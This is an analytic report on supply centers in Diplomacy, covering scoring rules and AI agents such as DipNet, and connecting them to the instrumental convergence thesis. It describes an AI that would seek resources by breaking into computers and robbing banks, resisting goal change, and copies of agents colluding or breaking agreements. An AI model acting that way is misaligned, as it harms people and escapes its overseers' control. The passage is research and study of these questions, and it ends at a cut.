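# Supply centers as resource and score in Diplomacy-playing AI agents

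## Supply centers in Diplomacy and the claim that most goals favor acquiring resources

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959, drawing on a Harvard course in nineteenth-century European history. Each player leads one great power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and tries to control a majority of the map's supply centers, the provinces that support armies and fleets. The game has no dice. After the players draw their countries at random, the outcome depends only on what they tell each other and the orders they give their pieces.

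Since 2019 researchers have trained neural networks to play Diplomacy, and more recently others have used general-purpose language models as players. These agents take territory, form alliances and break them. Their behavior seems relevant to an older argument about advanced AI, that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources. Supply centers are both a resource and the measure of who wins, so it is hard to say what can be inferred from an agent's pursuit of them.

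### Units, orders and one game year

The standard map has 75 provinces, including sea areas, and 34 of them contain a supply center (or "center"), according to *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019), the paper that introduced the agent DipNet. Russia starts with four home centers and every other power with three. The remaining twelve belong to nobody at first, but players usually capture them early. After that, a player can only gain a center by taking it from another player.

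A unit is an army or a fleet. Armies move over land, and fleets move over sea and along coasts. All units are equally strong, and no province can hold more than one. A player can keep one unit for each center they own.

Each turn, players secretly write one order for each of their units, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold (stay where it is), move to a neighboring province, or give up its own move to support another unit's hold or move by adding its strength. Moving into an occupied province is an attack. Fleets at sea can also convoy an army across the water. Before writing orders, the players talk for half an hour on the first turn and 15 minutes on each later one. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current rulebook, they may say anything they wish, and no agreement is binding, even in writing.

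A game year consists of a spring turn and a fall turn, followed by an adjustment of forces in winter. Suppose that in spring 1901 the German player moves the fleet in Kiel to Denmark, a neighboring neutral center. Denmark stays neutral at first, because ownership depends on who occupies a center at the end of the fall turn. The player therefore keeps the fleet there in the fall, and Germany gains the center. Germany now owns four centers but has only three units, so the player can build a fourth in winter.

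Germany cannot build the new unit in Denmark, however, because players build only in vacant home centers that they still control. If the two German armies have stayed in Berlin and Munich, only Kiel is available. From 1902 on, the fleet can leave Denmark, and Germany keeps the center until another player's unit ends a fall turn there.

A player who finishes the year with more units than centers must disband the surplus. One who has lost every home center can fight on with the remaining units but cannot build until they recapture one. Each capture can therefore help a player make the next. If Germany captures Denmark, for example, it can build a new army in Kiel and send it to attack Holland the next spring.

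### Bounces, allies and stabs

All units are equally strong, so a single unit cannot dislodge another that stays put, or take an empty province that another unit is also trying to enter. In an example from Renegade Game Studios, a German army in Berlin and a Russian army in Warsaw are both ordered into Silesia, the vacant province between them. Neither army moves, which players call a standoff or a bounce. To succeed, a moving unit and its supporters must outnumber whatever opposes them.

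Now suppose Austria has an army in Bohemia, which also borders Silesia. If the Austrian player orders it to support the Russian move, Russia arrives with a strength of two against one and takes the province, from which its army threatens Berlin and Munich. Austria gains no ground and has used its unit's turn to help another player advance. An order to support another player's unit is called a cross-power support. Paquette and colleagues describe it as one of the main ways players cooperate, and they use its frequency to study coalitions among their agents. Such support is also easy to disrupt. A German attack from Munich on the army in Bohemia would cancel the support even if the attack failed, and the Russian move would bounce again.

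Each player starts with three or four units and has several neighbors, so the defense can usually match any attack a player makes alone. Two players acting together can outnumber a third. But only one of them can own 18 of the 34 centers, so a player who wants to win outright must eventually turn on their partners, or at least reach 18 before them.

Players call the turning point a stab, which is an attack on a player who had reason to expect cooperation. Suppose that in the same corner of the map, in the fall, the Austrian army is in Galicia, which borders both Silesia and Warsaw. Austria has promised to support the Russian army into Silesia and has separately persuaded Germany to stay out. The Russian army leaves Warsaw as agreed, but the Austrian army moves into Warsaw instead of supporting it. With one order, Austria gains a center and Russia loses one of the four where it can build.

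A player can lie to another player without stabbing them. In another of the rulebook's examples, Russia promises to move an army out of Prussia but orders it to hold, which leaves two German units stuck behind it. Russia deceives Germany but attacks nobody. Anyone counting betrayals has to decide whether to count broken promises or attacks on allies, because the totals can be quite different.

Growth also carries a diplomatic risk. Paquette and colleagues note that when one power pulls ahead, the others commonly join forces to stop it and force a draw. Even Calhamer could not escape this. *On the Play of Postal Diplomacy* recounts a postal game begun in 1963 in which he played Germany, reached 14 centers by game year 1908 and finished with two in game year 1918. Capturing a center can make an enemy as well as add a unit, so a good player sometimes leaves one alone.

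### Press and no-press

Diplomacy players call the messages they send each other "press". In a press game, players can write to each other privately, while in the public-press variant everyone sees every message. No-press Diplomacy allows no messages.

Players can still cooperate without messages, because orders become public after each turn and can be used as signals. A player can offer an alliance by giving support that nobody asked for, or declare war by massing units on a border. Some online versions also accept orders that are impossible under the rules, and players use these as signals too. In an example from Paquette and colleagues, Russia orders its army in St. Petersburg to support an English army from Paris to London, which is impossible, to suggest that France should attack England.

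Paquette and colleagues chose the no-press game for DipNet so they could first teach an agent the mechanics without also having to teach it natural language. Stabs are possible in no-press games but harder to identify, because there is no promise on record. The victim's reason to expect cooperation has to come from earlier orders, such as several turns of mutual support or a border both sides had left undefended.

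### How a game ends

An outright win by one player with at least 18 centers is called a solo. Many games end without one. The surviving players can agree to a draw, which they share equally, or the game can stop at a turn or time limit set in advance. Under Renegade Game Studios' rules, the player with the most centers at that limit wins.

In a shared draw, a player with three centers does as well as one with fifteen, but at a time limit only the number of centers matters. Tournaments and AI researchers have adopted other scoring rules, and the value of one more center depends on which rule is used.

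### Final value, instrumental value and convergence

The argument that most goals favor acquiring resources relies on a distinction from the philosophy of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that some things are good for their own sake and others only for the sake of something else to which they are related. For example, a person may say that exercise is good because it promotes health. If asked why health is good, they may name a further benefit or say that it just is, which ends the chain of reasons.

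This report uses the term "final value" for the end of the chain. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) apply the term to what is valuable as an end, and they separate it from intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties. The distinction is useful for Diplomacy because nothing about Denmark considered by itself makes it worth having. Saying that something has value for an agent also doesn't imply that it is really good. Something has final value for an agent if the agent's goal counts it directly, and instrumental value if it helps achieve the goal.

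In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend, among other things, to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted this tendency. The standard illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes one whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would therefore adopt the subgoals of getting more of both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks, since nothing in its goal weighs against doing so. Money has only instrumental value to the robot, because a bank balance does not itself add to the number of games won.

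The robot is a thought experiment, and the generalization from it is based on reasoning about what rational agents would do. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a March 2008 lecture, states the broad premise that more space, time, matter and free energy help an agent better achieve almost any goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name and formulation. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals share certain instrumental values, because in many situations "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized." Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, which include acquiring resources, self-preservation, and protecting one's present goals from change.

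Bostrom claims that agents whose goals have nothing in common, such as making paperclips, counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi, would have reason to gather the same resources. This is easily confused with the weaker and more obvious claim that a single agent with a single goal has a use for money. Bostrom's claim is about reasons and need not involve an urge. He therefore avoids Omohundro's word "drive", remarking that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do it. Talk of an agent's "appetite" for centers deserves the same caution, because it describes a pattern in the agent's orders.

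Philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds. *Instrumental Divergence*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, tests it with decision theory. Bostrom himself says the case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. Agents who compete with others of similar power may not benefit from expanding, and he says strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways nobody fully understands. Diplomacy resembles this second case, because its seven players start with nearly equal strength and each can join a coalition against any of the others.

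### The double role of a center

A center has instrumental value to almost any Diplomacy player because it supports a unit, and units take and defend provinces. Unlike the chess robot's money, a center also counts toward winning. It therefore fits a class of goods described in Plato's *Republic* (in the annotated text hosted by Perseids), those that people love both for their own sake and for their consequences, such as sight and health.

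Capturing a supply center normally helps a player both support another unit and move closer to victory, but some centers matter mainly for one of these. A player who owns 18 centers after a fall turn wins immediately, so the eighteenth center counts toward the win but never supports a unit in play. If Germany takes Denmark in 1901 and has four centers, it is still far from 18, so Denmark is valuable mostly for the extra unit and the captures that unit makes possible. The rules also let a player decline a build, usually for diplomatic reasons, and keep the center without adding a unit.

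Under an older rule, in use in 1963, the winner was the player with a majority of the units on the board, according to *On the Play of Postal Diplomacy*. A center mattered only for the unit it supported, so a player who owned 18 centers but had no vacant home center to build in could have failed to win. People would have fought over the same provinces in much the same way under either rule, and an observer who saw only the moves would have had trouble telling which one was in force.

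AI agents raise the same difficulty for an observer. Suppose an agent playing Germany orders its fleet from Kiel to Denmark in 1901 and takes the center. Its designers may have rewarded it for every center it gained, in which case Denmark was part of its goal from the start. Or they may have rewarded only the final result, and the agent may have learned that players with more units tend to win. It may also have copied the move from thousands of human games without learning what the center is good for. The observer would see the same order in all three cases.

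Another difficulty is that instrumental convergence is a claim about agents whose final goals differ. A post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog observes that all seven powers in Diplomacy have the same, "entirely material" victory condition. To interpret a particular agent's pursuit of centers, one has to know at least what its designers rewarded, whether it learned from human games, and what a center was worth under the scoring rule it played by.

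## What one more supply center is worth under each scoring rule

The rulebook doesn't say how many points anyone should get for a game without a solo win. In Calhamer's draft of about 1958, all surviving powers "share the victory equally", as quoted in Luiz L.S. Neto's history of the draw rule in the hobby magazine *Diplomacy World* (2020). The 1961 edition changed this to an equal share in a draw and introduced the suggestion of a time limit.

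These rules are enough for a single casual game, but tournament organizers have to compare a ten-center draw on one board with a three-center draw on another. The World Diplomacy Database lists dozens of scoring systems for this, based on draws, center counts, ranks or a mixture.

### The formulas and where people use them

In the formulas below, C is the number of centers a player owns when the game ends, and each score is a share of the points available in that game.

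Solo scoring gives 1 to a player with at least 18 centers and 0 to everyone else. David Maletsky, in the same issue of *Diplomacy World*, objects that this would leave the overwhelming majority of players in a tournament tied. The rule is therefore more common as part of other systems, which give all the points to a solo winner and divide them some other way if there isn't one.

Under draw-size scoring, if no one wins solo, each player in the draw gets 1/N, where N is the number of players in it, and eliminated players get 0. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of blog posts, describes it as the natural choice for anyone who wants to score only wins, draws and losses. All rated games on the website PlayDip used it in 2019, according to *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (nopunin10did, 2019).

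Proportional scoring gives each player a share of the points equal to their number of centers divided by the total number of owned centers, which is normally 34. A player with a quarter of the centers gets a quarter of the points, according to a reply in the beginners' thread *Scoring systems and what they mean*. The website webDiplomacy used to offer a hybrid version called "points per supply center". According to another forum thread, *A New PPSC?*, it divided the points by center count only after a solo and split them evenly in a draw.

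If no one wins outright, sum-of-squares scoring gives each player the square of their supply center count divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. An outright winner takes the whole score. webDiplomacy now offers this system alongside draw-size scoring. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) describes these as the two most common scoring systems for draws and uses sum-of-squares in nearly all its experiments. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) also uses sum-of-squares for the games that CICERO, an agent that negotiates in natural language, played with people.

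### A worked example

Suppose a game stops with the seven players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers. The table shows the leader's share, and what it would have been with one more center taken from either the second-placed player or the weakest survivor.

| Scoring rule | Leader has 10 | Leader has 11, one taken from the 8-center player | Leader has 11, one taken from the 2-center player |
|---|---|---|---|
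| Solo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 1/6 (16.7%) | 1/6 (16.7%) | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| Proportional | 10/34 (29.4%) | 11/34 (32.4%) | 11/34 (32.4%) |
| Sum-of-squares | 100/238 (42.0%) | 121/244 (49.6%) | 121/256 (47.3%) |

Under sum-of-squares scoring, a center's value depends on who loses it. The leader's square rises from 100 to 121 whoever that is, but an 8-center player's square falls by 15 (from 64 to 49), while a 2-center player's falls by only 3 (from 4 to 1). The total of all squares is smaller when the center comes from the 8-center player, so the leader's share rises by 7.6 percentage points instead of 5.3.

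Under draw-size scoring, neither capture changes anyone's score, because six players are still alive. If the leader takes both of the weakest player's centers, however, five players remain and the leader's share rises from 1/6 to 1/5. Every other survivor also gains 3.3 points, including those who did nothing to help. Under sum-of-squares, taking two centers from the weakest player would bring the leader to 144/278 (51.8%), and taking two from the 8-center player would bring it to 144/254 (56.7%). If the game is about to stop, the leader therefore gains more by attacking the weakest player under draw-size scoring and the strongest rival under sum-of-squares.

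Tournament rules can make the value of a center more uneven than any of these formulas do. NADF's *World DipCon @Whipping 2025 Rules* (2024), written for the hobby's world championship, give 10 points per center when there is no solo. They add a bonus for rank, from 0 for seventh place to 66 for first, and a sole leader also gets 5 points for each center they have beyond second place's total. The leader in the example would score 176 points. Taking a center from the 8-center player would raise this to 196, while taking one from the 2-center player would raise it to 191.

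The rank bonus can make a single center worth much more than that. In NADF's worked scores, three players tied on 11 centers get 154 points each, while a player with 12 centers against two with 11 gets 191. A tied player who takes the fourth player's last center therefore gains 37 points.

### From 17 centers to 18

Suppose the leader has 17 centers and the other survivors have 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1. Under sum-of-squares, the leader's share is 289/356, or 81.2%. One more center gives the leader a solo win and raises the share to 100%. If the squares still applied at 18, taking a center from the 5-center player would raise the share only to 324/382, or 84.8%. Most of the 18.8-point gain therefore comes from the solo rule.

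The jump is larger under draw-size scoring, where the leader goes from 1/6 of the points to all of them. Under purely proportional scoring, the leader's share rises only from 17/34 to 18/34.

A solo also changes the other players' scores, which affects how hard they will fight to prevent it. On a board with 17, 10, 4 and 3 centers, the leader wins by capturing one center from the 3-center player. The 10-center player's score then falls to zero under sum-of-squares or draw-size scoring. Under NADF's rules, if the solo comes in 1910, that player drops from 155 points to 50, while the winner goes from 271 to 451.

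Under webDiplomacy's old hybrid, the same player would have gained from the defeat. A player received 25% for a four-way draw, but 29.4% for holding 10 of the 34 centers when someone else won solo. The thread *A New PPSC?* suggests that the rule was meant to help beginners, who would otherwise lose all their points if someone else reached 18 centers. The rule also weakened the coalition that normally forms against a leader.

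### Points now and units later

These figures assume that the game ends immediately after the capture. Usually it continues, and the new center may support another unit. A center's value therefore has two parts. Its point value is how much the capture would change the player's score if the game ended now. Its resource value is how much the extra unit adds to the player's expected final score, compared with making the same capture and getting no unit.

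This division comes from analyzing the rules, and a final score does not record the two parts separately. Players do calculate the first part. Brandon Fogel, also in *Diplomacy World*, compares scoring systems by how much the "next dot" changes a player's score ("dot" is players' slang for a center). He acknowledges that this measures only a capture's short-term effect, because he has found no manageable way to calculate what happens over several exchanges.

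A capture has effects beyond its point value and resource value. The victim may have to disband a unit, the capturing unit may end up in a better or worse position, and other players may unite against whoever is growing. A capture can therefore be a mistake even when both values are positive. But in some situations one of the values is zero or close to it, which makes it easier to see what a player is getting from a center.

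The clearest case of a center that counts only as score is one taken in the last fall of a game with a known end date. The games that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used to test CICERO ended after 1908. If the leader in the worked example took a center from the 8-center player in fall 1908, the leader's share of the score would rise from 42.0% to 49.6%, but the center would have no value as a resource because no unit built afterward could move. Attacking an ally is also less risky on the last turn, since the ally has no later turn in which to retaliate.

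Tournament players noticed long ago that centers can be worth capturing for points alone, regardless of the units they support. An article on tournament scoring in Diplomacy World describes players who colluded to grab five or six centers on the last move, and others who delayed a certain win to collect more centers. The writer proposed that scoring stop counting centers at 18.

Organizers can also hide the end date. Under NADF's rules, the final round ends between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m., and only the tournament directors know the exact time in advance. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used a random ending in their games with people. The game had a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, rising to 40% in 1913, and the players knew these odds. A unit built in winter 1910 therefore had an 80% chance of moving at least once, so a capture that fall still had some resource value.

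An early capture affects the final score only through what follows. If Germany takes Denmark in 1901 but has no centers left when the game ends, it scores zero under all four rules. The sum-of-squares formula would show a gain if applied in 1901, but scoring happens only at the end. To benefit, Germany has to keep Denmark until then or use the extra unit to gain something else. The exception is an agent like DipNet, whose designers rewarded it for each center as it gained it.

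A captured center can also fail to bring a new unit in the middle of the game, when the player has no free home center to build in. If German units occupy Kiel, Berlin and Munich at the end of the fall, a newly captured center adds to Germany's count but brings no build that winter. Germany can build in a later year if it moves a unit out of the way, so the resource value is usually delayed rather than lost. A player who has lost every home center must recapture one before building again.

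A capture that doesn't lead to a build may still keep an existing unit alive. If Germany gains one center and loses another in the same year, it builds nothing, but without the gain it might have had to disband a unit. A capture has no resource value when the player cannot build and its other centers already support all its units.

Under draw-size scoring, the reverse often happens, and a center brings a unit but no points. In the worked example, the leader gains no points by taking a center from the 8-center player if the game then stops. The capture is still useful if the new unit helps eliminate a player or reach 18 centers, and the center itself counts toward 18 even if it doesn't bring a unit.

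Players may thus capture the same center for different reasons under draw-size scoring and sum-of-squares scoring. In standard Diplomacy, they rarely have to choose between points and units, since building a unit doesn't lower their score. They do have to choose in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points by keeping fewer units than their centers allow.

### How scoring rules change human play

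*How to Play Diplomacy* (2018), a blog series, states that once there is a scoring system, players who want to do well will play to it. Most of the evidence for this comes from players describing their own games, often while arguing for the system they prefer, but their complaints largely match what the scoring formulas predict.

Critics of draw-size scoring say it endangers small players, though it appears to protect them. Because survivors share a draw equally, larger players have a reason to eliminate smaller ones before agreeing to it. Neto, drawing on earlier articles in *Diplomacy World*, reports that small players lose more often for this reason. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* also notes that players can increase their share of a draw by eliminating players who are not needed to hold it.

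A player in the thread *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* argues that the rulebook's equal sharing of draws encourages eliminations only if someone treats the points as a fixed sum, as a rating across many games does. That seems right. Someone playing a single game has no obvious reason to care whether a draw includes three people or four, so the incentive to eliminate players seems to come from the ranking rather than the draw rule.

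Neto's other complaint is that draw-size scoring makes it attractive to settle into a stable alliance and wait. A two-way draw gives each ally half the points, so if a failed stab would mean elimination, a player should try for a solo only if the attempt has a better than even chance of success. A poster in the webDiplomacy thread *Moderate scoring systems* points out that a solo attempt can also stop players across the board from finishing off a weak power, leaving more people to share the draw.

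Some players also find equal shares unfair. Playing England at World DipCon 8, David Norman overran the northern half of the board and eliminated both Germany and France. In *Scoring Draws*, he concludes that the word "equally" should come out of the draw rule.

Sum-of-squares scoring has almost the opposite problems. The player in *Moderate scoring systems* found that people with one or two centers had practically no incentive to keep fighting, while stronger players fought over centers that did nothing to secure a draw or a solo. In the worked example, the 2-center player would lose a share of only 4/238, or 1.7%, by being eliminated, compared with 16.7% under draw-size scoring.

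Another player in *Moderate scoring systems* finds sum-of-squares scoring too complicated for rules of thumb, which matters if players are supposed to respond to it. A later part of *Tournament Scoring* is more favorable, saying that squaring exaggerates small differences between players but makes dull games less likely. In the example, the leader has two more centers than the second-placed player, a lead worth 5.9 percentage points under proportional scoring and 15.1 under sum-of-squares.

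Organizers have tried to reduce the advantage that squaring gives to large center counts. *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* gives a player with C centers a weight of C² + 4C + 16, and a survivor's score is 100 times that weight divided by the total for all seven players. In the example, the leader would get 32.1 points instead of 42.0, and the 2-center player 5.8 instead of 1.7. A solo is worth 75 points under this system, which leaves a smaller gap between a very high-scoring draw and a win.

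Fogel's article in *Diplomacy World* includes a count of results as well as testimony. He helped design a scoring system called Tribute, which players began using in 2020. Each game is worth 100 points. If no one solos, survivors get one point per center and an equal share of the remaining 66 points. Each other survivor then gives the leader one point of tribute for every center the leader holds above six. In the worked example, the leader would get 41 points and the player with eight centers would get 15. If those two had tied at nine centers each, they would have split the tribute and scored 26 each.

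Tribute's designers wanted to make second place less rewarding, so that junior partners would turn on their allies. Players responded by arranging ties for first. In the first round of Weasel Moot, a Chicago tournament held online that year, five of seven games ended with a shared lead. Tribute was not the only cause, because the top seven players qualified for a final board and many said they were content with scores in the twenties, enough to qualify without becoming a target.

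The effect of the scoring rule is easier to see in the Virtual Diplomacy League, which used both Tribute and sum-of-squares in the same season. Fogel reports significantly more shared leads under Tribute. Only one of the league's first seven Tribute games ended in a tie for first, compared with three of the six played after Weasel Moot. The numbers are small and Fogel had an interest in the system, but players seem to have learned the tactic at Weasel Moot and brought it to the league.

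Shared leads were much rarer in the no-press tournaments that Fogel ran under Tribute, though he had no clean comparison with a similar group of players. A plausible explanation is that two allies who want to finish on the same number of centers may have to decide who takes the last one, which is hard without messages.

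## DipNet: an agent rewarded for each center it gains

Until 2019, the strongest Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. Paquette and colleagues then built DipNet, a neural network that learned from human games. They trained two versions. The imitation agent learned only to predict what orders people would give. The self-play agent started as a copy of that network and continued learning by playing against itself, receiving a reward for every center it gained.

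### Learning from 156,468 human games

The collection came from a website where people play Diplomacy. Of its 156,468 games, 33,279 were no-press games on the standard map, 105,266 had private messages, and 1,290 had public messages. The rest used other maps. The researchers did not have the text of the private messages, so DipNet learned mostly from orders without the conversations that explained them. If Austria supported Russia into Silesia because the two players had agreed on it, the data included the support but not the agreement. DipNet also learned from every player's orders, including those of players who lost, because Paquette and colleagues got their best results that way.

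For each location on the map, the network receives a description of what is there (the unit, its owner, and the owner of any center) and of the orders given in the last movement phase, which help reveal who is working with whom. Sixteen layers then repeatedly combine each location's information with that of its neighbors, so a unit several provinces away can influence an order. The last part of the network writes the orders one unit at a time, roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right, choosing only legal orders and taking into account those already chosen. Writing them in sequence helps with coordination, since a support order does nothing unless another unit makes the matching move.

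Training increased the probability that the network assigned to the orders people had given. On games held back for testing, the network correctly predicted 61.3% of individual orders when given the player's earlier orders for the same turn, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders. An untrained network restricted to legal orders scored 6.6% and 4.2%.

The imitation agent learns to copy human moves and gets no reward for having centers. If people playing Germany tend to send the fleet from Kiel to Denmark in 1901, the agent will too, but it would have learned to stay in Kiel just as readily if people had done that.

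### Half a point now and half a point later

In the self-play stage, one network played all seven powers for about a million steps. It learned through advantage actor-critic, a method that uses a value function to estimate how much reward a player can expect from a position. Orders become more probable if they bring more reward than the estimate and less probable if they bring less. Both the network and the value function had already been trained on human games.

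The reward was the average of two parts:

- A center part, which paid +1 whenever the player gained a center and −1 whenever it lost one.
- A final part, which paid 34 points to the winner of a solo. In a draw, the surviving players divided the 34 points in proportion to their centers.

Suppose a player starts with 3 centers and finishes with 10 in a draw, with all 34 centers owned. The center part of the reward adds up to 7, regardless of which centers the player won and lost along the way. The final part is 10, because each center earns one of the 34 points. The total reward is (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5. With 11 centers, the total would be (8 + 11)/2 = 9.5, so each captured center still held at the end adds 1, half on capture and half when the game ends.

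The same calculation gives the reward for other results, for a player who starts with 3 centers:

| Result | Center part | Final part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 10 centers when someone else wins solo | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Draw with 10 centers | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Draw with 17 centers | 14 | 17 | 15.5 |
| Solo with 18 centers | 15 | 34 | 24.5 |

The eighteenth center is worth 9 points, compared with 1 for each earlier center. The final part alone would make the jump larger, with the eighteenth center worth 17 times as much as any earlier one. The center part also rewards a player for holding centers in a game that someone else wins, much as webDiplomacy's old hybrid scoring did. An agent with this reward has less reason than a human tournament player to give up a center to stop a solo.

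These totals leave out discounting, the usual practice of counting later rewards for slightly less. With discounting, an agent gains some reward overall from capturing a center and later losing it. If each step of delay reduced a reward by 1%, for instance, losing the center 20 steps after capturing it would leave the agent about 0.09 points ahead. Early captures would also be worth more than late ones, even ignoring any unit they support.

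Paquette and colleagues explain that a Diplomacy game contains a long sequence of positions with several orders in each, which makes it very hard for a learning algorithm to work out which orders caused a win or a loss. They therefore rewarded DipNet for each center it gained, so that it received feedback immediately after a capture. Giving extra reward for intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and the researchers found that it helped in training.

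### GreedyBot, DumbBot and Albert

The researchers tested DipNet mainly in games where one agent played one power and copies of another agent played the other six. The simplest opponent chose legal orders at random. The next, GreedyBot, tries to conquer neighboring centers but cannot support an attack.

DumbBot gives every province a value, ranks its possible orders by those values and applies some rules to keep its units from getting in each other's way. David Norman wrote it in two days, according to *David's Diplomacy AI Page*. He made it for the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, a hobbyist project that Burgess, in *Diplomacy World Interview with David Norman*, dates to 2002.

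Albert was the strongest program before DipNet. Its programmer writes in *About the AI* that it considers every power's best moves and repeatedly revises its estimate of how likely each set of orders is. Albert also forms alliances without messages, and its programmer adjusted it by hand to be less greedy for centers when dealing with allies.

| Other agent | Solo wins by one imitation agent against six of the other | Solo wins by one of the other against six imitation agents |
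|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 0% |
| GreedyBot | 97.8% | 0% |
| DumbBot | 74.8% | 0% |
| Albert | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| Self-play DipNet | 6.2% | 14.0% |

If an "appetite" for centers means only a pattern in the orders, GreedyBot has as strong an appetite as any player discussed here, yet it plays very badly. It doesn't use supports, so it cannot take a defended center. Playing alone against six imitation agents, it lost all its centers in 91.5% of games. GreedyBot is not evidence that agents learn that resources are useful, because its programmer wrote it to go after the nearest centers and gave it no further goal that they could serve.

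The two DipNets are harder to rank. The self-play agent came first, either by winning solo or by leading a draw, in 17.5% of its games against six imitation agents, slightly above the 14.3% (one in seven) expected among equal players. The imitation agent came first in only 6.5% of its games against six self-play agents. But the researchers' TrueSkill ratings, which estimate playing strength from game results, were 28.1 for the imitation agent and 27.4 for the self-play agent, too close to show which was stronger.

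One conference reviewer of Paquette and colleagues' paper objected that these games could not show which agent was stronger, because the self-play agent had started from the imitation agent and so had, in effect, trained against it. Another warned that copies of a self-trained agent may learn to collude implicitly, which would disadvantage any outsider playing against six of them. The 6.2% would then partly measure how well the six copies worked together.

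DeepMind researchers later tried the same learning method on an improved version of the network and also found no significant improvement over imitation (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*). Most of DipNet's skill at taking centers therefore seems to have come from the human games, and rewarding it for each center added little.

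DipNet is now weak for a Diplomacy agent. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used an imitation-trained DipNet as a baseline in a group of five agents that also included CICERO. DipNet averaged 1.8% under sum-of-squares scoring, where an even share is 14.3%. They still used it to stand in for human play when generating training data for their own agent.

### Support for other players' units

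To study cooperation, Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each version of the network, with that version playing all seven powers, and calculated two ratios. One is the share of all support orders that go to another power's unit. The other is the share of those cross-power supports that are effective, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without them. For example, if Austria's army in Bohemia supports a Russian move into Silesia, the support is effective when a German army is trying to enter the same province, but not when no one else is, because Russia would have got in anyway.

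Multiplying the ratios gives a third figure, the number of effective cross-power supports in every 1,000 support orders.

| Players | Cross-power share of supports | Effective share of those | Effective per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| Self-play agent | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| People, no press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| People, public press | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14.3 |
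| People, private press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |

With private messages, people supported each other about as often as they did with no messages, but their support was three times as likely to make a difference. After self-play, the agent supported other powers more often, but the share of those supports that were effective fell by almost half. Effective support for other powers also fell as a share of all supports.

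An ineffective support isn't always wasted, because it can be an offer of alliance. A reviewer suggested that such signals lower the human no-press figure of 7.7%. The self-play agent's extra supports could in principle be signals too, but the ratios can't show whether they are. The frequency of support means little by itself. A version of the network that could not see the board gave 12.1% of its supports to other powers, more than either DipNet, but only 0.62% of those were effective.

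Paquette and colleagues explain the decline by comparing it with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each does better in any single round by refusing, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Earlier research had found that simple policy-gradient methods, the family that includes actor-critic learning, fail to learn cooperation in this game. These methods adjust each player's behavior to its own reward without accounting for how the adjustment will change what the other players learn. The researchers suggested trying algorithms that account for this effect.

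That is plausible, but the reward itself could also explain the decline, and the researchers did not test this. If Austria helps Russia capture a center, only Russia receives the half point. Austria benefits only if Russia returns the favor some turns later, and the learning algorithm then has to connect that benefit with the earlier support. The researchers had added the center part of the reward because such distant connections are hard to learn, but it immediately rewards only captures, not help. Training the same network with only the final part of the reward would have shown whether the center part contributed to the decline.

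The ratios also count only the help a power gave, not its later attacks on the player it had helped, so they don't measure how often either DipNet stabbed an ally.

### Centers inside the reward, units outside it

The self-play agent's captures can't show that an agent with some other goal would find territory useful, because this agent was trained partly to gain centers. Its reward gave centers final value in the sense used here. Removing the reward for each center gained would not have been enough to change this, because the reward for a draw also depended on how many centers the agent held.

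The imitation agent seems more promising because its training never rewarded capturing a center. But it copied people who were trying to win, and it could reproduce their captures without having their reasons for making them.

Units offer a better test than centers of whether the agent learned to seek resources as a means to its goal. DipNet's reward gave nothing for an army or a fleet, so any value a unit had for the self-play agent was instrumental. Building one also takes an explicit order, and a power that submits no build order in winter goes without the unit. An agent that learned from this reward alone to build whenever it could would have discovered a means that its designers had not rewarded. The discovery would be modest, confined to one game and one goal, but it would concern a resource rather than the score.

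DipNet can't provide even this evidence, because it had already learned from human games to build units before self-play began. The evidence would have to come from an agent trained without human games, such as DORA, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues also trained without reward shaping (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021).

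## DeepMind's agents: learning from game results and breaking agreements

In 2020 Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind trained Diplomacy agents without DipNet's reward for each supply center captured, so all the reward came at the end of the game. Their actor-critic agent trained this way barely improved on imitation, so the capture reward probably hadn't held DipNet back. After they changed the learning method, self-play produced much stronger agents. Two years later a team with some of the same members gave these agents a way to make agreements and wrote versions that broke their agreements.

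### Sampled Best Response, step by step

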